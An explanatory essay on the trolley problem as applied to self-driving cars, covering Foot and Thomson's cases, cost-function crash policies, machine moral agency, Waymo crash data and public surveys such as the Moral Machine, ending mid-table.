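# The trolley problem, self-driving cars and whether ethical decisions require consciousness

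## The trolley problem, the self-driving car and the idea of a moral agent

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may kill one person to save several others. In its best-known case, a runaway trolley (a tram) is heading for five people, and someone can send it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original case in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in 1976. Since about 2015, philosophers, psychologists and journalists have applied it to self-driving cars, meaning cars whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions, with no human ready to take over.

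Companies already run self-driving cars as taxis in parts of several American and Chinese cities. Like any vehicle, a self-driving car can face a crash dilemma, a situation where every available manoeuvre puts someone at serious risk. How it acts then is determined by its crash policy, a rule or weighting that its makers fix before it drives. What the policy should be is an ethical question, but whether a machine that follows it makes an ethical decision depends on what kind of thing the machine is.

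### Foot's tram driver

The tram driver first appeared as a minor figure in an argument about abortion. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) examines a doctrine that Catholic moralists use. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm she foresees, but she may not aim at it as her goal or as a means to her goal.

Foot compared two cases. In one, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who did it, and can save the five only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In both cases one death would save five people, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should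 steer towards the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of framing an innocent person.

Double effect explains this, since only the judge needs his victim to die. Foot pointed out that if the man on the track saved himself by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. But if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

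Foot had once thought such arguments conclusive. She came to prefer an explanation based on two kinds of duty, negative duties to refrain from injuring people and positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge is weighing a duty to help five people against a duty not to injure one, so he cannot decide by numbers alone, as the driver can. The same distinction applies to Foot's medical examples. A doctor may withhold a scarce drug from a patient who needs the whole supply and give it to five who need a fifth each, because the choice is between helping one person and helping five, but she may not kill someone to make a life-saving serum from his body.

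### Thomson's bystander and the man on the footbridge

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, agreed that Foot's answer works for the driver. If he fails to turn, he kills five people, so he is choosing between killing five and killing one. Thomson then described a case in which the trolley's brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can reach a switch that would turn the trolley. This bystander lets five people die if he does nothing, but kills one if he throws the switch. On the view that killing one is worse than letting five die, he ought to leave the switch alone, but Thomson judged that he may throw it.

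So killing one to save five is sometimes permissible, even for someone who could have stood back. In another case, a person stands on a footbridge over the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. A shove would topple the man into the trolley's path, and his body would stop it. But everyone Thomson asked said that the shove would be wrong. They said the same about a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to get organs for five dying patients.

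The trolley problem, strictly speaking, is to explain why the bystander may redirect the trolley but may not push the man, when one person dies and five live in each case. Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem* that people often introduce the puzzle with a single tragic choice, but in the academic literature it arises only from comparing two cases with equal harms and different verdicts. Lawlor (2021) complains in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that writers on driverless cars keep missing this and treat the problem as the question of what to do at the switch.

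Thomson's solution had two conditions. First, the bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead. Second, the means he uses do not in themselves infringe any right of the one. A case of Foot's illustrates the first condition. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas seems wrong, and Thomson's explanation is that the fumes are a new threat. Pushing a man off the footbridge meets the first condition but fails the second, because it infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Turning the trolley, by contrast, would wrong nobody if it somehow missed the person on the track.

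A simpler idea would be that the pusher uses the heavy man as a mere means. Thomson doubted this because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one man on it stops the trolley from reaching them. In this variant, the bystander needs the man to be there, just as the surgeon needs the visitor. She could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference.

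Her two conditions sort the cases better than they explain them, and she said it was unclear to her why redirecting an existing threat should get special treatment. She later gave up her view that the bystander may turn the trolley. Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, sets out her 2008 argument, which adds a third track with the bystander himself standing on it. She argues that he may decline to turn the trolley onto himself, but that he can then hardly force the same sacrifice on a stranger, so he must let the trolley run on. Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and William FitzPatrick, still hold that he may turn it.

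### Which of them does a car resemble?

In her 2013 Tanner Lectures at Berkeley on the trolley problem, Kamm compared the questions that trolley cases raise to a detective's questions about who did it and how. The push and switch cases differ in how the one person dies, while the driver and bystander cases differ in who acts. With a self-driving car, it is far from obvious who is acting.

Lawlor observes that most writers who apply the trolley problem to automated vehicles use the bystander version. Physically, though, the car is much closer to Foot's driver, because a car that stays in its lane and runs into five pedestrians hits them itself. This is true even if the car "did nothing" but stay on course. Thomson noted that the driver may do no more than sit there as his trolley hits the five, and she still counted this as killing them.

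What the car should do depends partly on whether it is more like the driver or the bystander. If it is like the driver, it injures someone whichever path it takes, and Foot's reasoning favours the path that does the least injury. If it is like the bystander, swerving into the one person needs a special justification, and even then it may be optional. In 1985, Thomson still thought that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to.

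The people around the car are harder to place in the trolley problem than the car itself. Someone dozing on the back seat resembles the innocent passenger in Thomson's 1976 paper, who did not start the trolley but can steer it or let it run. The manufacturer resembles the driver because it set the car going, but it settled the crash policy months or years before anyone stepped into the road. In another of Thomson's cases, the surgeon's five patients are dying because he carelessly gave them the wrong drug. If he lets them die, he will have killed them, so in a sense he too must kill five or kill one. He still may not cut up the healthy visitor. Endangering the five does not entitle him to injure a sixth person for their sake, and a manufacturer likewise cannot claim the driver's permission merely because it launched the car.

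Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, argues that whether a driverless car does harm or only allows it is not yet settled, and perhaps has no determinate answer. On her account, an agent does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects the agent's behaviour to the injury. The fact that Bob pushed a boulder is substantial, while the fact that his car was not parked where it would have stopped the boulder is normally only a background condition. Negative facts can become substantial, however, when they go against what everyone takes for granted. A failure to brake might therefore count as doing harm or as allowing it, depending on what people expect of driverless cars, and those expectations are still forming. Woollard adds a complication that no human trolley case has. The machine is the immediate agent, but people designed it, and designing a machine to do harm may not have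 the same moral weight as doing the harm oneself.

All this supposes that crash dilemmas resemble trolley cases in the first place, which many critics deny.

### How driving software reaches an action

A self-driving car's computer repeats the same cycle many times a second. In the conventional design it has five steps.

1. **Detecting.** Software turns the readings of cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance by laser) into a list of objects. Each has a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist", and the software attaches a degree of confidence to these estimates.
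2. **Predicting.** For every moving object it estimates several paths that the object might take over the next few seconds, with a probability for each.
3. **Proposing.** It generates candidate paths for the car itself, combinations of steering and braking that the tyres and the road allow.
4. **Scoring.** A cost function, which is a formula that gives each candidate a single number, adds up penalties for the risk of collision, for breaking traffic rules, for harsh braking and for delay. The candidate with the lowest total wins.
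5. **Acting.** The computer sends the first moments of the winning path to the steering and brakes, and starts again with fresh readings.

In Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, Heather Roff treats the whole cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a decision-maker that cannot observe the state of the world directly. The decision-maker assigns probabilities to the possible states and picks the action with the highest expected value. A value function measures how good each outcome is, and a cost function is the same measure with the sign reversed.

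A moral weighting enters most visibly at the scoring step. Take expected harm, which is the sum over all affected people of the probability of injury times its severity. If person *i* has probability *pᵢ* of an injury of severity *sᵢ*, and the engineers give that person's injury a weight *wᵢ*, the harm part of a path's cost is

cost = Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

With every weight at 1, this is expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that braking in lane carries a 50% chance of hitting a pedestrian with severity 6 on a ten-point scale, for an expected harm of 3.0. Swerving carries a 20% chance of hitting a cyclist with severity 9 and a 10% chance of injuring the car's passenger with severity 4, for a total of 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so the car swerves. If the engineers add a penalty of 1 for leaving the lane, the total for swerving rises to 3.2 and the car brakes. Counting the passenger's injury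 four times over instead has the same effect, since it raises the total for swerving to 3.4. In both versions, one number determines whether the pedestrian or the cyclist bears the risk, even though nobody has written a rule about pedestrians and cyclists.

Instead of writing such numbers by hand, engineers can have the software learn its scoring from recordings of human drivers or from rewards in a simulator. Some developers train a single neural network that goes from camera images to a path, with no separate cost function to inspect. The weighting then depends on which drives went into the training data and what earned a reward. If the recorded drivers tended to protect themselves, the network may well do the same without anyone intending it. Woollard reports an argument by Basl and Behrends that developers of learned systems must still choose what to focus on in training, and that teaching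 a car to behave well in trolley-like cases may make it perform worse elsewhere.

The earlier steps limit what any weighting can do. Lawlor doubts that a car could reliably judge the ages of the people in front of it. If it could not, a rule that favours children would be hard to apply. The cost function also cannot weigh an object that the software fails to detect. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes a 2016 crash in which a man died when the Tesla he was in hit a white truck. The car was in "autopilot" mode, a system meant to assist a human driver, and its sensors had not properly distinguished the truck from the bright sky.

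### Agents, patients and consciousness

People say that the car "decides" or "chooses" in this process, and these words can mean very little or a great deal. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) roughly defines an agent as an entity that can be the source of action. A moral agent can also act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for its own sake.

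A baby in a pram on a crossing is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a simple animal that feels pain but cannot make justified choices. Müller notes that philosophers normally assume every moral agent is also a moral patient, and that they tend to connect the kind of personhood responsibility requires with free will and consciousness. If a car qualified as a moral agent, either its owner could wrong it, perhaps by scrapping it, or, contrary to the usual assumption, it would be responsible for its conduct even though nothing done to it mattered for its own sake.

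In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences that feel like something from the inside, and this is what "consciousness" usually means in the debate over machines. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, memory and the control of action, whether or not anything is felt. Sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. Véliz distinguishes the two because a being could conceivably have experiences without feeling pleasure or pain.

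When a child runs into the road, a human driver has all of these at once. There is something it is like to see the child, she uses that information to brake, and she is horrified. A self-driving car also uses its estimate of the child's position for prediction, planning and braking, which at least loosely resembles access consciousness. How closely depends on how much reasoning the definition requires. Véliz concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove it of rocks either, and she thinks there is not enough evidence to suggest that either can feel.

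### Moor's four classes of machine

In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed a scale that much of the literature on machine ethics still uses. The first three columns below follow the summaries by Müller and Véliz. Moor's examples in those columns don't include a car, so the last column adds a car example for each class.

| Class | What puts something in it | Moor's example | As a car |
|---|---|---|---|
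| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences | A robot jockey | Any automated car that can hit someone |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers had ethics in mind and built it to behave safely | A safe autopilot | A car with a speed cap and automatic emergency braking, whose software never compares one person's risk with another's |
| Explicit ethical agent | It handles ethical considerations itself | A machine that uses formal methods to estimate utility | A car that computes expected harm for each path and weighs the cyclist's risk against the passenger's |
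| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and can justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will | An average adult human | No existing car; it would have to grasp why the cyclist's life matters, and be able to defend its crash policy or reject it |

The boundary of the third class, explicit agents, is unclear. Müller's example requires only a formal estimate of utility, so a planner with expected harm in its cost function seems to qualify. Véliz describes explicit agents as able to identify ethical problems and work out solutions for themselves. By that standard the planner fails, because the engineers identified the problem and the planner only performs the calculation they specified. (Véliz also argues that the third and fourth classes are really one.) A car with a single trained network might make exactly the same swerve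 as the car with the explicit formula and still count only as an implicit agent, because nothing in it represents harm as such. The scale sorts machines partly by what goes on inside them, so a car's behaviour alone does not show which class it belongs to.

### Which choice is right, and who is choosing

What a self-driving car should do and whether the car itself makes the choice are separate questions. Someone can consistently believe that a car should brake in its lane and never swerve into a bystander, and also that the car decides nothing because its makers decided for it. Someone else can consistently believe that the car is a moral agent and that it chose badly. When traffic engineers set the timing of a pedestrian light, they weigh one group's safety against another's delay without having to ask whether the light is a moral agent.

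The trolley problem and the question of consciousness both concern who the moral agent is. For Foot and Thomson, the right choice depends partly on who is acting and how that person is related to the harm. Many philosophers accept a consciousness requirement, the claim that only a phenomenally conscious being can be a moral agent. If they are right, and if cars feel nothing, then the moral choice belongs to the people who built the car, put it on the road or allowed it there. We would then have to ask whether those people are more like the trolley's driver or the bystander.

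## Whether a car's crash choices resemble trolley cases

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether crash dilemmas are similar enough to trolley cases for it to be useful to compare a self-driving car to the trolley's driver or a bystander. They disagree partly about the facts, since nobody knows exactly how often a self-driving car has no harmless option, and partly about the purpose of thought experiments.

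### Why some philosophers accept the comparison

The philosopher Patrick Lin compared crash choices to trolley cases in one of the earliest papers on the ethics of self-driving cars. Nyholm quotes him as writing in 2015 that the trolley dilemma "may now occur in the real world". Lin starts from the fact that some crashes are unavoidable, because an animal or a pedestrian can enter the road too close to the car for it to stop. The car's response still affects who gets hurt and how badly, so its software needs some way of ranking bad outcomes.

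Lin doubts the usual reply that the car should just brake, because on a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, a hard stop may injure more people than steering around the obstacle. His example is an animal on the road. Driving over a squirrel is safer than swerving, but a deer is heavy enough to injure the people in the car. Where traffic drives on the right, swerving right may put the car into a ditch or a tree, and swerving left may put it in front of oncoming traffic. Better sensors could establish how big the animal is and whether the other lane is clear, but somebody still has to decide how much a small chance of a head-on collision should count against a large chance of hitting the deer.

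The transport engineer Noah Goodall also argued that automated cars would sometimes crash and that their behaviour just before a crash would have a moral side. On this view, the software embodies a choice even if nobody meant to make one, because even a simple rule that favours staying in lane can determine whom the car hits. Lin thinks the makers also have less excuse than a human driver, who may swerve into another family in a panic. Roff, writing for Brookings, quotes him as saying that programmers "do have the time to get it right".

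Geoff Keeling defends the comparison without claiming that trolley-like crashes are likely. As Nyholm explains, Keeling treats them as idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics. That law assumes molecules that take up no space and do not attract each other. No real gas fits these assumptions, but the law still describes how pressure depends on temperature. Similarly, an artificially simple crash can test a principle. Suppose five people have caused the danger by running into the road for a dare, and a car can spare them only by mounting the pavement and killing someone at a bus stop. If that would be wrong, the principle that a car should always minimise deaths is false or incomplete, however rarely such crashes happen.

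Idealisations have limits, though. The ideal gas law is inaccurate when a gas is close to turning liquid, because the forces it ignores become important. Critics of the trolley comparison think it ignores things that are important in every crash.

### What trolley cases leave out

In 2016, Nyholm and his colleague Jilles Smids concluded that the trolley literature was a poor guide to crash policies. Goodall published a similar criticism that year. He still thought crash software raised moral questions, but he wanted engineers to approach them as risk management.

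Both papers stressed that everyone in a trolley case knows what will happen. If the bystander throws the switch, the five live and the one dies. A car's software has only probabilities, and the injuries could range from a bruise to death. People who agree about certain harms can still disagree about risks. Suppose a car must either kill one person for certain or expose each of five people to a 20% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but people may disagree about which is worse, and their judgments about the switch and footbridge cases don't settle that disagreement.

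A defender of the trolley comparison can answer that certainty is the extreme end of risk. A policy for risky choices must also give acceptable answers as the probabilities approach 100%, so trolley verdicts rule out some policies but leave many others possible. For example, one policy might count every risk, while another ignores any risk below one in a million. Both treat a certain death the same way, but they would produce very different driving because most risks in ordinary traffic are tiny.

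A bystander has seconds to act, whereas a car company has months or years to write its crash policy. But philosophers can take their time deciding what the bystander should do, so this difference is smaller than it looks. In 1996, Kamm even imagined a self-driving ambulance, an example that Nyholm recounts. Its makers had to decide in advance whether to program it to rush dying patients to hospital even if it would hit pedestrians on the way.

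More importantly, a policy applies to many crashes, and people can react to it. Lin describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so hitting him does less harm in that one crash. But a policy of hitting riders with helmets would make wearing a helmet more dangerous, and some riders might stop wearing one.

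The bystander in a trolley case decides alone, whereas manufacturers, regulators, lawyers and customers all influence a crash policy. In Thomson's 1985 account, the bystander could throw the switch or leave it and do nothing wrong either way. A regulator can't treat the choice as optional, because it owes a reason to the people whom either choice would endanger. Johannes Himmelreich concludes that the problem is political, because people will go on disagreeing about the ethics and a society still needs a procedure for settling on a policy. According to Nyholm, Himmelreich means something like John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral views support the same arrangement for their own reasons. People who take part in such a procedure still need arguments for preferring one policy to another, and Foot and Thomson supplied some of them.

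Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm describes a student who asks whether someone who pushed the heavy man would go to jail, and a teacher who tells the class to think only about the right thing to do. After a real crash, people immediately ask who was responsible. Responsibility can also matter before a crash, in deciding who should bear the risk. The five and the one on the tracks are equally innocent, but on a road one person may have created the danger by driving recklessly. Antti Kauppinen and Kamm think this person may be liable to bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution.

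This is a serious gap in the standard cases, though not in the method. Thomson's surgeon was already responsible for the danger to his five patients because he had given them the wrong drug. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find another useful distinction in the early trolley papers, between people who are involved in a dangerous situation and those who are not. A driver in the next lane has chosen to take part in traffic, while a customer at a pavement café has not. It may therefore be worse for a car to steer into the café than into the next lane. It is less clear whether a child walking to school along the same pavement is involved.

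Nassim JafariNaimi objects that trolley thinking reduces the ethics of driving to numbers. This is a fair complaint about some uses of it, but Foot and Thomson invented their cases to show that counting lives is not enough. Nyholm now thinks comparing crashes with trolley cases is worthwhile even if the critics are right, because listing the differences is a good way to find out what a crash policy has to take into account.

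### What a solution to the trolley problem would teach

The philosopher Peter Königs distinguishes two ways to apply trolley cases to self-driving cars: matching cases and looking for principles. Someone who matches cases reasons that because pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, a car would be wrong to do anything that resembles the push. Königs thinks this almost never works, since real crashes differ from trolley cases in too many ways that could matter morally. Principles are more likely to carry over. Suppose philosophers showed that pushing the man is wrong and flipping the switch is permissible because the pusher aims at a harm that the bystander only foresees. That difference would probably matter on the road too, alongside risk and responsibility.

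Königs doubts that anyone will find such a principle. After half a century of attempts, no proposal has convinced most philosophers, and some of the verdicts look arbitrary. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people reject pushing the heavy man off the footbridge, but most accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor opened by a switch. It is hard to see why a trapdoor should make killing him acceptable.

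Königs therefore treats the trolley problem as a paradox. We react to the cases as if they differ morally, but we can't find a difference between them that seems to matter. He proposes that we stop trusting these reactions. If they mislead us about trolleys, they probably mislead us about car crashes too, which are similar but more complicated. This would also be a reason not to rely on the Moral Machine, an online survey of millions of people's reactions to crash dilemmas, to decide what cars ought to do. He would rely instead on more general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that people in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians.

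One objection is that these general judgements might summarise our reactions to many cases and so inherit the same errors. Königs answers that only a small share of those cases are trolley or crash cases. This is plausible for the value of saving more lives, which people learn to recognise in medicine, war and natural disasters. It is less plausible for Hübner and White's distinction between involved and uninvolved people, which they drew from the trolley papers.

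Engineers need general judgements whatever they think of the trolley problem. In the car's cost function, they set a weight on a pedestrian's injury that stays the same on every street, rather than entering a verdict for each possible crash.

### Ordinary driving and the statistical trolley problem

Nyholm retells a story about the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to one person or to five. She thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood applied her answer to trolleys. Applied to cars, her answer draws attention to what happens long before a crash.

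Himmelreich makes a related argument about what he calls mundane situations, such as when a car approaches a crossing where a parked van blocks the view, or turns across oncoming traffic. How slowly the car approaches, or how large a gap it waits for, affects several people's safety and everyone's travel time. These situations arise constantly, and because every car with the same software handles them the same way, one poor setting affects a whole fleet.

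Roff reaches a similar conclusion in her Brookings paper by considering how planning software works. A bystander makes one choice, but the software makes a long series of them, each depending on what the car has observed so far and what it may observe next. She adds that a system that learns from rewards would have to go through trolley-like situations hundreds or thousands of times in training, and its engineers would have to specify the right answer beforehand. "Unless one already knows the right answer," she writes, "the math cannot help". Philosophers have not agreed on the answer, and even a well-trained system may behave unexpectedly in a situation unlike any in its training.

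Roff's argument works well against the idea that engineers could install the correct response to each dilemma. It does not refute Lin, because Roff accepts that objectives will conflict and that engineers must decide which takes priority. She gives the example of saving energy at the expense of comfort. One person's safety can conflict with another's in the same way. Roff denies that setting such priorities returns us to the trolley problem, so her disagreement with Lin is partly about terminology.

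Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, describe a "statistical trolley dilemma," a version of the problem that does not depend on any single crash. One of their examples is the bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle. It protects the vehicle in a collision but makes the collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. A driver who fits one is not choosing a victim, but over many collisions bull bars shift harm onto pedestrians, and European regulators restricted them.

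The same can happen with a line of software. A fleet of self-driving cars might overtake cyclists 100 million times. Leaving a wider gap protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. The figures in this table are invented.

| Gap between car and cyclist | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 1.3 m | 17 | 11 | 28 |
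| 1.5 m | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 2.0 m | 6 | 34 | 40 |

When a car passes a cyclist at a distance of 1.5 metres, the cyclist's chance of dying is one in ten million. No single pass is a dilemma, and in almost all of them nothing happens. Over many passes, however, widening the gap from 1.0 to 1.5 metres saves 20 cyclists and kills 13 more car occupants. An engineer who aims only to minimise deaths will reject the narrowest and widest settings but can't choose between 1.3 and 1.5 metres, because 28 people die at either setting. At 1.5 metres, seven fewer cyclists and seven more car occupants die than at 1.3.

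The engineer's choice of gap resembles the bystander's choice more closely than any single pass does, because it trades some deaths for others. But it differs in ways that may matter. Nobody knows who the victims will be when the engineer picks the gap, and each cyclist faces a very small risk instead of certain death. Many cyclists also travel by car, so they may gain from a setting on one day and lose from it on another. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the other lane is clear, which would protect everyone but take longer.

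The engineer also would not have such a table. In this example, a company would probably need several hundred million passes to tell the 1.3 and 1.5 metre settings apart by counting deaths. It has to pick a gap before then, using simulations and records of near misses.

### What crash records show

The best independent evidence on robotaxi crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In July 2026 it published a study of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

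Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade journal, reports that researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' vehicles with the automation switched on, and kept only the 22% they judged likely to be reportable. Waymo accounted for 89 of these. Of those 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or roughly one every 780,000 miles.

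Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a 76% reduction in crashes in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, though the sample there was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

The kinds of crash also differed. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), an IIHS researcher said the cars "have never run off the road into trees".

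Waymo's own figures cover a much longer distance, about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, regardless of who was at fault. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, it reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes. That works out to about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

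There are reasons for caution about Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo applies a 32% correction to the figures for human injury crashes, because people do not report every minor collision. Waymo also lacks enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people in old cars, and think the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Infobae also cites Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases. Federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo vehicles in six months, though they count any physical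 contact as a crash. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

These figures don't measure how often cars face crash dilemmas. If Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries in 271 million miles, dilemmas that end in serious injury must be rare, at least on the city streets where the company operates. But a crash report usually doesn't show which other manoeuvres the car could have made. A robotaxi hit from behind at a red light may have had no choice to make. Another car might swerve around a child and narrowly miss a cyclist without generating a crash report, even though both were at serious risk.

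Some published estimates of how often dilemmas occur have little support. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) state that a car can resolve more than 99.5% of safety-critical situations by slowing, changing course or stopping. They attribute this figure to engineering analyses, but the source they cite is a philosophical article by Nyholm and Smids.

Even very rare dilemmas could be numerous across a whole country. According to Infobae, Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. At three serious crashes per 271 million miles, there would be about 33,000 serious crashes a year. If one in a hundred involved a dilemma, that would be more than 300 a year. This estimate is rough because it extends a very small number of crashes in five metropolitan areas to the whole country, and the one-in-a-hundred figure is invented.

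### Can good design prevent the dilemma?

David Twohig, a former Waymo manager, says in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not. In his view, a self-driving car must never end up in such a situation, and its engineers design it so that it never reacts too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops self-driving trucks, also disputes that the trolley problem is realistic.

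Nyholm summarises Rebecca Davnall's more limited argument that, if a car is working normally and someone is inside its braking distance, it is always safest to brake hard rather than swerve. Lin's wet road and close-following lorry suggest that this is not always true. Even if Davnall is right, braking in lane is itself a crash policy, which protects people beside the lane and leaves the person in front to take whatever impact remains.

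Twohig's stronger claim runs into the physics of stopping. If a car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to respond and then slows at rate *a*, its stopping distance is

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

Suppose a self-driving car responds in half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres to stop. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car will still be moving at about 44 km/h when it reaches her. To stop in time, it would have to be going about 32 km/h or slower. If the child steps out only 5 metres ahead, the limit is about 20 km/h.

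A car could avoid hitting a child who steps out from behind a parked van by crawling past every parked van, and near a school perhaps it should. But a company that wants useful taxis won't have them crawl everywhere. How much the car slows down depends on how the company weighs the risk to the child against the passengers' time and the delay to other traffic. Even with careful design, the company still has to make this ethical choice, but it makes it earlier, when it decides how fast the car may drive where its view is blocked.

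Other dangers are outside the software's control. Human drivers still run into the back of Waymo's cars. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, using data up to June 2025, and found that the one most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off. Planning software designed for a car with four working wheels can't guarantee a safe stop after losing one.

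Stopping is not always harmless either. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, and some sent remote staff requests for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and several cars sat at junctions with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and Slotkin reports no crashes or injuries. In this case, stopping when in doubt delayed people, but it could do more harm if a stopped car blocked a fire engine.

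### When the software gets the scene wrong

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, but a human operator was behind the wheel, so it was not a self-driving car in the strict sense. The official investigation pointed to a failure other than a machine choosing badly between lives.

Chen and colleagues summarise the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision. The software then kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "unknown", so the prediction and planning software could not find a reasonable way to avoid her.

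At 70 km/h, a car covers more than 110 metres in six seconds, and under the braking assumptions above it could stop in less than 40. The software could have saved Herzberg without sacrificing anyone if it had recognised that something was moving into its path and braked.

A different moral weighting would not have helped much either. The software estimates the probability of injury before it compares possible victims. If it wrongly puts that probability near zero, the expected harm of hitting a pedestrian stays near zero even when the weight on the pedestrian's life is very large.

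Uber made ethically important choices before the crash. According to Chen and colleagues, it had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, and the investigation found problems with the company's safety culture. An emergency braking system that brakes hard for every uncertain object will sometimes stop for a plastic bag and risk a collision from behind, while one that brakes only when detection is certain will sometimes brake too late for a person. Engineers have to decide how much evidence should trigger braking, and that decision divides risk between the people in front of the car and the people inside and behind it.

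## What people say the car should do

When engineers set a self-driving car's passing distance or braking threshold, they divide risk among road users. Some psychologists and computer scientists argue that the public's moral judgements should inform these choices, and since 2015 researchers have collected millions of answers about whom the car should spare.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, give a mainly practical argument for asking the public what self-driving cars should do. The cars can prevent crashes only if people ride in them and tolerate them on the roads. If ethicists all agreed on a crash policy that the public found repugnant, people would go on driving themselves and the agreement would be useless. Another argument is democratic, since pedestrians never consented to the software in the cars around them, and public consultation is a common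 way to give people a say over risks they can't avoid. A bolder argument is that widespread moral judgements are evidence of what is right, but its defenders have to answer Königs's doubts about trusting anyone's reactions to such cases.

These arguments still apply even though crash dilemmas are rare. Awad and colleagues think a society needs to agree on an answer even if the question seldom arises. Shariff told Inside Science that driverless cars will be "constantly making decisions that redistribute risk away from some people and towards others".

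### Six surveys and a social dilemma

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. They dropped people who failed an easy question about the traffic situation they had just considered, typically about a tenth of the sample.

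| Survey | Participants | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral for the car to kill its one passenger or ten pedestrians? | 76% favoured sacrificing the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a casualty-minimising car, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
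| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several algorithms? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 33 for purchase |
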